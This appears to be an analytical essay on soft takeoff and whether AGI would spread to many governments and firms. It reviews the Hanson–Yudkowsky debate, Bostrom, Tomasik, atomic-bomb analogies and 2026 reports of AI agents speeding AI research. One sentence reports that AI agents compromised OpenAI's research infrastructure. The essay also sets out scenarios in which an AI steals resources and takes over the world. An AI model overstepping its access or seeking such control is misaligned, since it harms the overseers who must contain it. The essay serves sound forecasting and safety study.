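# Soft Takeoff and the Spread of AGI: Whether Every Major Government and Company Would Have One

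## The scenario and the argument it supports

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all cognitive work at least about as well as people can. Soft takeoff is a forecast in which AI progresses from roughly human ability to far beyond it over years or decades. In many versions, a large number of governments and companies make this progress at about the same time. In the most extreme version, published papers and university courses explain how to build an AGI. A few firms build one first, and four years later the United States, China, India and France each have their own, as do the large banks, the oil companies, the car makers and the drug companies.

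In the early months of the fictional scenario *Brainstorming*, researchers publish papers with titles like "A Self-Analyzing Agent with Mood Swings", and the ideas accumulate until several people are close to a working design. Axim, a firm that has hired a good share of the field's most creative minds, finds one first. Six months later, an employee at the European headquarters of BitWise, a smaller competitor, finds one too.

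Many people who accept this picture conclude that it would matter little who built AGI first, while those who expect one AI to dominate conclude the opposite. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the reasoning is that a single dominant AI gives humanity one chance to get that AI's goals right, so the people who know how to do that must also win the race, because a runner-up with the right method would come too late. Some US policy advice has also favoured racing. In a 2024 report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

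### Models, weights and copies

Today's leading AI models are large neural networks, and an AGI built by present methods would be one too. Developers start with random values for the network's internal numbers, called weights, of which there may be a trillion. Software gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. In later rounds the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, which the developers save as a file. A trillion weights take up a terabyte or two and fit on a portable drive. To run the model, a computer loads the file and uses the weights to compute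 a reply to each request, one word or fragment at a time.

AGI therefore requires a great deal of computing power, or compute, to train the model, and more for every copy running at a given moment. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded and published research on AI forecasting, says that AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional could transform the world if there is enough compute to run enough copies.

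### Speed and spread

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers differ on when it starts and ends. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, defines it as running from some threshold, often human level, to a superintelligence able to control the fate of civilisation. Open Philanthropy starts counting well before anyone has an AGI. It measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

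Sources also differ on what counts as soft. Gopal Sarma's *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) describes a hard takeoff as lasting minutes, hours or days and a soft one as lasting perhaps many months or years. LessWrong defines a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades, either because the learning method is too demanding for the hardware or because the AI has to wait for real-world feedback. A ten-month takeoff would be soft by Sarma's definition but too fast to be soft by LessWrong's.

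These definitions are all based on how long the transition takes. Its length matters, in Sarma's view, because a slow transition may give people time to intervene if the first systems have design flaws. This reasoning does not depend on how many parties own the systems.

Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, uses the words differently. He describes a hard takeoff as one computer or set of computers rapidly becoming superintelligent on its own, and a soft takeoff as AI transforming the whole of society "in a more distributed, continuous fashion". His definition of a soft takeoff combines a claim about speed ("continuous") with a claim about spread ("distributed"). He writes that how long the process takes may not be the best way to divide up the scenarios, and that for practical purposes he would rather ask whether a few developers or society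 at large will control the outcome. The textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats speed and the concentration of power as separate questions, alongside whether progress is smooth or jumpy and how alike the various AI systems are.

A takeoff can be fast without being concentrated in one laboratory. In the classic hard takeoff, which is both, a laboratory's system might discover on a Monday how to improve its own training and by Friday out-think every human institution, while competitors still run last month's models. If a university group instead made the same discovery and posted it online, and it worked on chips that forty companies and a dozen governments already owned, AI would surpass human ability in the same week, but in about fifty places.

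Slow progress can leave one government just as far ahead. Suppose a government moves its best AI researchers to a guarded site, buys most of the world's advanced chips and publishes nothing. Its systems improve a little each quarter for twelve years, while outsiders stay close to where they started. Tomasik allows that governments might take over AI research, as in the Manhattan Project, and keep the advances secret, and he would still expect new abilities to arrive in small steps. For the opening scenario to come about over the same twelve years, each new method would have to reach the other large players within months. "Soft takeoff" in its plain sense means only that progress is gradual, so the term doesn't specify whether advances spread or stay with one government.

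A world is unipolar if one party holds dominant AI power and multipolar if several hold comparable power. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Koichi Takahashi (2023) distinguishes two kinds of world with many AIs. In what he calls the multipolar scenario, one AI could in principle take over, but treaties or other political obstacles prevent it. In his ecosystem scenario, AI reaches a limit before any single system could take over, leaving a web of interdependent AIs that, like the power grid, nobody can switch off.

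Diffusion is the spread of AI capabilities from the first builder to other states and firms. Adoption is the spread of AI use inside an economy, army or organisation that already has access to it. A government may acquire an AGI years before most of its ministries make much use of it.

### Three ways to have an AGI

Saying that a company "has" an AGI can mean that it can build one, holds a copy of one, or rents access to one from someone else.

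A builder understands the method and has the staff, data and compute to carry it out. It can also make the next version, changing whatever it likes, without permission from anyone abroad or from a model supplier.

Whoever holds a copy of a model's weights may have bought them, stolen them, or downloaded them if the model is open-weight (one whose weights anyone may download). Theft is a real possibility because, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the research organisation RAND found that keeping weights from determined, well-resourced states may be impossible without government help. With enough chips, the holder can run the model indefinitely, and the original developer cannot remotely withdraw a file stored on someone else's machines. But while the developer works on a successor, the holder still has the model as it was when copied, unless it can improve that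 model itself.

A renter sends requests over the internet to a model that stays on its owner's computers. The owner sets the price, can refuse requests or cut the customer off, and can keep its best model for itself. A defence ministry that rents an AGI from a foreign firm could lose access if the two governments fall out. Some renters can train their own model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. They then hold that model's weights, though it is usually weaker than the one they rent.

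The prediction that every major government and company will have an AGI is much more likely to come true if renting one counts as having it than if only building one does. If renting counts, a single owner could supply everyone, and the prediction would come true even in a thoroughly unipolar world.

### The argument

The step from soft takeoff to "it matters little who is first" usually goes by quickly, and the people who take it seldom spell it out. The following version, in five premises, is a reconstruction:

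1. No project pulls far ahead of the others.
2. Those who know the design principles of AGI can build one.
3. They do so soon after the first AGI appears.
4. A short lead does not let the leader dominate.
5. The owners of AGIs have comparable power and check one another.

Therefore it matters little who builds AGI first.

Design principles are the general method, such as training a very large network to predict text and then having it practise on tasks. They do not include the engineering detail, data or compute needed to carry it out. The leader is whoever has the most capable AI at a given time, and a follower is anyone behind. The calendar lag between them is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and the capability gap is the difference in what the two can do at the same moment. A "short" lead in the argument means a short calendar lag.

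To dominate here means to have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Takahashi quotes Bostrom's definition of this as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". Takahashi's own test is worded more strictly, requiring the dominant party to have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make.

The premises describe three successive periods. Before anyone has an AGI, several projects stay close behind the leader. Then one party has an AGI and the rest do not. This period is brief because the principles are known and the followers are quick, and nothing irreversible happens during it because a brief lead confers no decisive advantage. Afterwards, the owners keep one another in check. If all of these premises are right, who builds the first AGI never determines who has power later. If one is wrong, the conclusion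 may be wrong too. A leader able to dominate within six months, for example, could stop any follower from building an AGI in the seventh.

A soft takeoff would not by itself mean that every major government and company had AGI. Gradual progress gives some reason to expect developers to stay close together, but it doesn't show whether knowing the method is enough to build AGI, or whether a bank's AGI could match a superpower's. Defining "soft" as "distributed" assumes that others will quickly follow the first developer, and makes it easy to overlook that this claim needs evidence.

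### Who holds the premises

Tomasik gives a long statement of the outlook behind the argument in an essay he first wrote in May 2014 and last updated in January 2019, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that hosts it. AGI seemed far off to him then, and his median guess was about ninety years. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) opens *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* with a much shorter statement, a one-paragraph paraphrase of a view he had heard several times, often from people who cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He wrote it down in order to argue that a gradual takeoff could still give one project control of the world.

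According to the paraphrase, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. AI should therefore develop as the Industrial Revolution did, through continuous growth spread over many projects and factions. Tomasik reaches the same conclusion by looking at how AI is made. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Eliezer Yudkowsky over hard takeoff. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Tomasik infers that no single insight is likely to make an "astronomical difference". He thinks the most groundbreaking advances in machine learning might halve an error rate, which can be worth a lot of money but falls far short of the many orders of magnitude that stories of hard takeoff tend to assume. In his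 experience, data matter more than algorithms, and hardware limits how much data anyone can use. He also cites the futurist Anders Sandberg's point that a growing body of knowledge forces people to specialise, so a small group will lack the know-how to get far ahead in every area at once.

Tomasik argues that self-improving AI would not necessarily break this pattern. He expresses the worry that it would as two equations for the intelligence of AI systems, *I*, over time. While humans do the engineering, growth is linear, with d*I*/d*t* = *c*. Once AIs design AIs, the rate depends on how intelligent they already are, so d*I*/d*t* = *kI* and growth is exponential, with *I* = *Ae^(kt)*. He answers that the constants matter. If *I* starts at 100, human engineers add 10 points a year, and self-improvement runs at 2% a year, the self-improving system gains about 2 points in its first year and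 takes about eighty years to reach a pace of 10 points a year. He also sees no reason why the growth rate should be proportional to intelligence, since the problems may get harder as the systems grow. And he thinks it is usually easier to improve something far dumber than oneself than something equally smart, which implies that AI should be "exploding" faster now, while humans do the engineering, than later.

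He finds the argument from speed more persuasive. Digital minds could think thousands of times faster than people and copy themselves in large numbers, and he counts this among the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid from the outside. Here he comes closest to saying that others can build what the leader builds. He writes that the first project would not be the only one with these advantages, because any wealthy and technologically sophisticated group not too far behind the cutting edge could amplify its work in the same way. This claim is narrower than the premise in the reconstruction, because the groups that follow need money, skill and a position near the front, as well as knowledge of the method.

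He expects them to be quick because many of the intermediate steps towards AGI are commercially useful and so "should diffuse widely". In his view, ordinary programmers' tools will already include whatever helps the first near-human AI with software development. Elsewhere in the essay he says that a company catching up has an easier job than the market leader, since it knows what to aim for and which designs to reverse-engineer. In Kokotajlo's paraphrase, the technology instead spreads through "a combination of trade and technology stealing", which might give a follower finished models or just the knowledge to make them. Takahashi assumes from the start that technology diffuses at a constant rate, so that everyone shares an invention after a certain time.

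According to the paraphrase, nobody should expect a leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because there will always be other projects that are "only slightly less powerful". Tomasik finds it extremely unlikely that any of the AI companies of the day, including DeepMind, would reach world dominance on its own, but he is much less confident about states. He notes that the United States had a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 and did not bomb the Soviet Union out of existence, and that a country with the only superintelligence might hold back in the same way. Because the United States chose to hold back, the example doesn't support the premise that a leader would be unable to dominate. He adds that AI would give the leading country much better tools for watching and controlling others than any government had in the 1940s. It might therefore keep its monopoly without drastic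 measures, or outcompete everyone else economically.

The last step of the argument is that power stays balanced among owners. In the paraphrase, coalitions form against whoever is ahead and cancel out the technological advantage. Takahashi again assumes that temporary imbalances of power settle into an equilibrium, but adds that a chance event can lock in a lead first. Tomasik writes that in a slow scenario many systems of comparable ability might maintain "a balance of power, at least for a while". In the long run, however, he thinks a singleton is plausible, meaning a single agent or a stable alliance that controls everything. His reason is that a computer, unlike a human king, can reprogram its servants to want to obey.

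One of the timelines Tomasik invents to get readers thinking shows how the balance of power might end. Around 2040, the United States, China, Russia, France and other military powers invest heavily in AGI research. By 2065, armies keep many AIs of comparable level that police one another. In 2085, China and the United States go to war. Within days it is clear that China will win, and a year later the other countries are joining its sphere of influence and sending it their best engineers. Tomasik expects most of the story to be wrong, but it describes a gradual takeoff in which several well-armed countries have AIs and one of them still wins.

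Tomasik applies this conclusion to the question of where people who want to do good should put their effort. If one company's AGI were going to take over the world, they should seek influence inside that company above almost anything else. Tomasik calls this plan "probably naive". He thinks influence over AI companies is valuable, but not vastly more valuable than influence over other powerful people. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter had suggested that competition among AIs might make initial conditions irrelevant. Tomasik replies in a footnote that Hutter may be right, but that many paths in evolution depended on particular events such as asteroid impacts, and he thinks the same is true of the power of nations and companies.

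## Whether one project could pull away from the rest

The longest argument about premise 1, that no project pulls far ahead of the others, began on a blog in late 2008, when Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky traded dozens of posts about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. They debated it again in person in 2011, and in 2013 Yudkowsky's institute published the whole exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's name for a jump in ability that takes weeks or hours and ends with one AI far smarter than anything around it.

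Both men expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth enormously, but they disagreed about where the growth would happen. In a local takeoff, it happens inside one project, whose AI improves mostly through its own work. In a global takeoff, thousands of AIs, their owners and the businesses around them improve together, each using what the others discover. A global takeoff would not contradict premise 1, however fast it was.

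### One team, one discovery

Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints a passage in which Hanson describes the local version in order to argue against it. In this scenario, a small team with one AI system and a tiny share of the world's resources finds and applies a large improvement to the AI's architecture, the overall design of its software. The improved AI helps the team quickly find several related improvements. Together, these make the AI better than the rest of the world combined at inventing things, or at stealing them. It uses that ability to acquire more resources, grows until it outweighs the world economy, and takes over. The whole process takes between days and months.

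For one project to pull away from the rest, a very powerful set of design improvements has to exist, and one team has to find it first and keep it secret for long enough. Hanson thought this scenario sounded like a comic book with a super-villain.

Hanson compared this idea with the real case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. If self-improvement could put a small group far ahead of the rest of the world, Engelbart's group had an excellent head start. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never seem to have made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that a useful tool takes a few key insights plus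 "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the self-improvement loop had been too weak, because better tools did not improve the engineers' brains.

Hanson's more general case begins with the point Tomasik took from him, that the choice of architecture rarely matters much. Progress in algorithms also seemed to him to follow progress in hardware. He doubted that intelligence is one thing that a discovery could improve. He used the word to mean being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate skills, or modules. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but he pointed out that this would happen even without a single underlying ability if each test drew on many modules. A system that innovates well in all areas probably needs thousands of good modules. A much better innovator would need much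 better versions of most of them, which is more than one team can produce.

Trade also makes it harder for one project to pull away. A team that improves a module usually sells access to it, spends the income on further work, and buys other teams' modules. If it keeps its improvements to itself, it loses that income and still has to out-invent everyone who is trading.

Hanson lists fifteen objections of this kind in a single paragraph of his book. A reader complained in a comment on Muehlhauser's post that the works Hanson cites support much weaker claims than the ones he makes, and Muehlhauser agreed.

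The objections all concern how fast the leader's AI would improve compared with everyone else's. Suppose the leader's AI is 10% better than the others, on some scale, and AI-assisted research doubles the ability of everyone's AI each year. After five years the leader's AI is 32 times better than it was, but still only 10% better than the others. If the leader's AI instead doubles in ability every six months while the others double every year, after five years it is about 35 times as good as theirs. Self-improvement happens in both cases. Hanson wanted to know what would cause the second, given that the rest of the world would also be using AI to improve AI.

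### Why knowledge might stay put

Yudkowsky gives his fullest answer in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He borrows *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. For AI, *k* is how much further improvement an AI gets from each unit of improvement it puts back into its own design. If *k* is one half, a first gain of 1 leads to a gain of 0.5, then 0.25, and the total never passes 2. If *k* is above one, each gain is bigger than the last, and growth continues until some other resource runs out.

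Yudkowsky took Hanson to believe that *k* is slightly above one for the world as a whole and that no single AI could contribute more than a tiny fraction of the total. Yudkowsky thought *k* could be far above one for a single AI. Human inventors have never been able to use their inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could rewrite its own algorithms, or buy or steal more hardware.

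The country with the most knowledge doesn't generally pull further ahead every year, even though knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. When Yudkowsky was writing, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%. He attributed this to China catching up on things other people had already worked out, which it could import cheaply. Hominids, however, moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because none of the genes that improved hominid brains ever reached the chimpanzees. Whether a lead compounds therefore depends on whether improvements stay with whoever made them, and Yudkowsky thought AI projects might be more like species than like countries.

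Hanson instead thinks people pulled ahead of other primates mainly because they could learn from one another. But human culture didn't pass to chimpanzees either, so the example supports Yudkowsky's point under either explanation.

He then described two extreme outcomes and the conditions that would go with each:

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the AIs | So varied that one project's improvements are of little use to another | Similar enough to exchange code and learned content |
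| Secrecy | Leading projects publish little | Selling an innovation pays better than hoarding it |
| Number of projects | Small | Very large |
| Where improvements come from | The leading AI's work on itself | The world's other AIs, and academics who publish |
| What becomes of a small lead | A late burst of growth makes it enormous | Laggards catch up on cheap knowledge |

Yudkowsky relied heavily on the burst of growth, during which, he wrote, a seven-day lead might grow so large that the leading AI could shut down its competitor. This could happen even if the competitor improved just as fast. If ability doubles every day, a project that follows exactly the same path a week later has 1/128 of the leader's ability. He also imagined a discovery that delivers superintelligence five seconds after someone makes it, though he called this too extreme to be plausible. Nobody else would make the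 same discovery within those five seconds, and its owner would have no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars, because keeping it secret a little longer would bring control of everything.

This argument is much weaker in a soft takeoff. If ability doubles every year, a week's lead makes a project only a little over 1% more capable than its rival. People who expect gradual progress but still fear that one project will pull away have to base that fear on the other conditions, especially incompatible designs and secrecy.

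Yudkowsky leaned towards the local outcome, mainly because he expected the returns to self-improvement to be so large. He was less sure that AI designs would stay different from one another. AI projects at the time had little in common, but he respected Hanson's argument that new technologies start out in many forms and then settle on a few. Chess programs had also improved faster once their makers published the code. He said this had shifted his view significantly, enough that he found the global outcome "not completely unthinkable".

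In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that one project could pull away from the rest even if takeoff lasted months or years. He called a takeoff of that length moderate, one of minutes, hours or days fast, and one of decades or centuries slow. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, and that one project would then probably go through it alone unless competitors had arranged beforehand to collaborate closely. His reason was that competitors in past technology races, such as those for nuclear weapons and rockets, had usually finished too far apart for two of them to be in such a takeoff at the same time. A two-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition but soft by LessWrong's, so if he was right, gradual progress of that kind offers little protection against a single winner.

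In a review of Bostrom's book, Hanson objected to a graph of a single AI system's ability over time. The system's ability shoots up after what Bostrom calls the crossover, where the system starts to do most of the work of improving itself, while the lines for everyone else stay flat. Hanson asked why they would stay flat when everyone else is innovating as hard as they can with much the same software. He compared this to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might picture one blacksmith forging an industry by himself and using it to make the whole town submit to him.

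This is a good argument against a small, isolated team pulling away from the rest. It is weaker against a project that already has a large share of the world's AI researchers and chips, since such a project wouldn't have to out-invent everyone starting from nothing.

### How the predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay written when OpenAI's GPT-4 was new, scores the predictions the two men made during their debate. It gives Yudkowsky a clear win on two of them. The first was about Cyc, a project to enter the world's common-sense knowledge by hand as millions of logical statements. Hanson had thought it promising, while Yudkowsky had called nearly all of it bogus. On the second, Hanson had thought scanned copies of human brains were slightly more likely to arrive before hand-coded AI than after it.

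Hanson's predictions have held up better than Yudkowsky's on the questions closest to premise 1. Yudkowsky expected AIs to differ so much internally that neither learned content nor design improvements would transfer easily between them. The field has since settled on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer. A better transformer helps with speech, images and text, and any laboratory that learns of the improvement can use it. Developers routinely take a network someone else trained and adapt it to a new task.

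The essay also favours Hanson on hardware. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even one from 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's with the right program. But the breakthrough that people usually date to 2012 came from running an old method on graphics chips, which made a much bigger network possible. Training compute then doubled about every six months for the next eight years.

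The evidence on other points is mixed. Yudkowsky thought that a good enough design could do without most of what humanity has learned. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying any human games, but GPT-4, a far more general system, learned from much of what people have written. Yudkowsky also expected roughly ten big insights, perhaps only one or two, to separate the AI of his day from something superhuman. But OpenAI's chief executive said that the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from a hundred or so small improvements. On the other hand, one fairly simple design now writes essays, programs and legal memos, which fits poorly with Hanson's picture of thousands of separately built modules.

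The essay concludes that Hanson did a little better. Several commenters disagreed. One thought the point about learned content should go to Yudkowsky, because language models can't directly transfer what they have learned to each other. A model can train on another's output, but developers mostly discard the old model and train a new one. Another commenter gave Yudkowsky the point for very general designs and Hanson the points for compute, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

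The objection about language models is fair, but it matters less for premise 1 than it may seem. A follower doesn't need to copy the leader's learned content if it can learn the leader's method and train its own model, and Hanson was right about methods. Later evidence for this comes from reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster at about the time the first of these models came out in 2024. The idea was a big step, of the sort Yudkowsky had in mind, but other developers soon had reasoning models too.

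Compatible designs make it possible for an improvement to spread, but its owner can still refuse to publish it, and secrecy was also on Yudkowsky's list. The importance of compute makes it impossible for a lone genius to pull ahead, but it also favors whoever can afford the most chips.

### When AI does the research

Neither man had data on AIs that improve AIs, but by 2026 the leading companies were collecting some. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For every day of human work, its research staff were getting 3.1 working days from AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI was aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

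EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results of a November follow-up that estimated how often the agents finish a job with no human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

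An AI company can use the agents it sells in its own research. When OpenAI trains a better model, its researchers can use it before any customer can. The model helps them build the next one, and if that one is even better at research, the gains compound inside OpenAI. This is the loop in Yudkowsky's local takeoff. Success rates that double or more in seven months suggest that the loop is getting stronger.

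Much still limits how far agents can speed up research. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and that agents do hardly any high-level planning. In the first half of the year, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. As agents take over the work that is easy to automate, the remaining work becomes the bottleneck. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time and agents multiply the output of code by eight. Under a common economic formula, in which extra code partly makes up for a shortage of other work, total research would increase by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of human thought, the factor is only about 1.8.

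The loop is also expensive, and OpenAI sometimes has to stop it. The heaviest users at OpenAI run up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security. Its chief scientist has since called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

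METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR staff spent eleven weeks there with access to internal data and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the old pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

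People have drawn different conclusions from such figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AIs design their successors without human help, less than a year away. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which would put Yudkowsky's *k* at very roughly 0.1 to 0.2. He wrote this before METR published its findings, and in November he complained that Anthropic had held back the most important evidence. His later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares the length of task that AI can reliably complete inside companies with the length forecasters infer from benchmarks. The inferred lengths are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long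 for Google. A doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself, because a loop with *k* below one also speeds up progress for a while before it levels off.

For premise 1, however, the strength of the loop matters less than whether one company's loop is stronger than everyone else's. METR's data contain a hint that Anthropic's might be, since the speed-up was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. But METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. OpenAI and Google also use agents in their research, so they have loops of their own.

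Secrecy makes it hard to tell who is ahead. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic shows up clearly only when one counts its unreleased models, which outsiders can neither use nor study. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The remark supports both sides of the old debate, because Anthropic evidently believes, as Hanson predicted, that its competitors could use what it knows, but it is keeping that knowledge to itself, which is what Yudkowsky feared.

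Nothing so far shows one company pulling away from its closest competitors in the way Yudkowsky described. It may be easier for several companies to pull away from the rest together. If AI agents double the pace of research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of the three gains on the others, but a car maker or mid-sized government that trains its own models without such agents falls behind them all. It can rent the agents they sell, but not the ones they keep for themselves, and it would have to pay thousands of dollars a day for each researcher who used them as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do.

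## Knowing the design principles and being able to build

Premise 2 assumes that a car maker with a complete account of how the first AGI works could build its own. The account would give it the design principles, but it would also need other inputs, most of which are expensive or take years to acquire. The table lists seven inputs and their counterparts for an atomic bomb, the main historical test of the premise.

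| Input | For a large AI model | For an atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|
| General principle | Train a very large network to predict text, then have it practise on tasks | Assemble enough fissile material, quickly enough, for an explosive chain reaction |
| Engineering detail | Code that divides the training among thousands of chips | Drawings, measurements and production methods |
| Tacit knowledge | A feel for which problems in a training run matter | A feel for which small changes to a design matter |
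| Data | Text, and tasks with answers that software can check | Measurements of materials and explosions |
| Skilled people | Researchers and engineers who have trained large models | Physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers |
| Physical means | Compute | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Money | Mostly for compute | Mostly for the plants that make the uranium or plutonium |

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. The owner of engineering details can write them down and choose whether to keep them secret. A spy can copy a drawing or a file of code, but a follower who lacks the tacit knowledge has to hire someone who has it or learn by trial and error.

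### When money is enough

If the US government had spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use this example to show that money helps little while the basic science is missing, because nobody knows what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists had split the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that thousands of people could work on at the same time. Levin and Maas say such a problem has a large "surface area". They call the period that begins then, when only engineering and spending remain, a "runway".

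They compared a sprint to AGI with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which took about 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year. That share of GDP was roughly $80 billion a year when they wrote. The Human Genome Project had cost about $400 million a year in the same dollars. They thought a sprint to AGI would be beyond private companies and within reach of only a few of the richest states.

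Reaching the runway would change what governments want. While no amount of money could produce AGI soon, a government loses little by letting its researchers publish and by signing international agreements. Once it believes that enough money would produce AGI, it has to assume that its rivals believe so too. Levin and Maas expect it to start trying to build AGI at once, even if it is unsure that the science is ready, and even if no government wants to use AGI to dominate others. It might also tighten its rules on immigration, exports and intellectual property. This is a problem for premise 2, because governments would have the most reason to stop publication at about the time the published principles become good enough to build from.

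Levin and Maas list several signs that a field has reached the runway. Researchers can name the remaining sub-problems and try several approaches to each in parallel. They can predict how much performance a given amount of compute or data will produce, and they get test results quickly. Progress depends more on capital than on a few brilliant people. The last sign is that those who know most change their behaviour. For example, a laboratory may suddenly seek far more money, or a government may become nationalistic about AI.

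In 2020 they judged that the runway probably still lay ahead, partly because no AI laboratory had even a multibillion-dollar annual budget. That evidence has since reversed. Several technology companies each spend more than $80 billion a year, much of it on data centres for AI, and a US government commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. But spending can be premature. From 1983 to 1993, the US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on what would now count as an AGI project, though it had only a primitive idea of what AGI would involve.

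If the field is on a runway, premise 2 is true of the very few who can pay. Levin and Maas also consider a case with no runway, where the premise would hold much more widely. In that case, AGI arrives through one last discovery that costs almost nothing to apply and works on existing machines, so every owner of a large data centre could use it as soon as they heard of it. Levin and Maas think this would be surprising, since the atomic bomb, the moon landing and the sequencing of the human genome all took large-scale engineering.

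### What the United States published in 1945

The US government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, an official account of the atomic bomb, within days of destroying Nagasaki. Smyth, the head of Princeton's physics department, wrote it for engineers and scientists who could explain the bomb's potential to their fellow citizens.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also wanted Smyth's report to show the project's half a million or so workers what they could now talk about, according to the historian of nuclear secrecy Wellerstein (2017) in *The Smyth Report*. Anything left out of the report was still secret. The security rules allowed only information that was already known, fairly obvious, or of "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Basic physics passed this test more easily than chemistry or engineering, and Smyth, a physicist,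 was inclined to think it the most important part anyway. The report reads like an account of how to make a bomb but leaves out most of what a bomb-maker would need. In August 1944, the physics divisions had only about a fifth of the staff at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in a CIA journal, identifies one of the gaps in the report, which covers the uranium bomb at some length but has little on the plutonium bomb. The chemistry and machining of plutonium were among the project's real secrets.

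Even so, the British government agreed to publication only under pressure, and critics argued that the report would help the Soviet Union. But by then anyone who read a newspaper knew that a bomb was possible, which was the most useful fact.

### Three physicists and a bomb on paper

Two decades later, US officials tested how far someone could get with publicly available information. The National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified records of the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, told two physicists with new doctorates to design a bomb that would give a small nation some influence in foreign affairs. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the following year. They could use a computer and any unclassified publication, but no classified information.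 Their supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give anything away.

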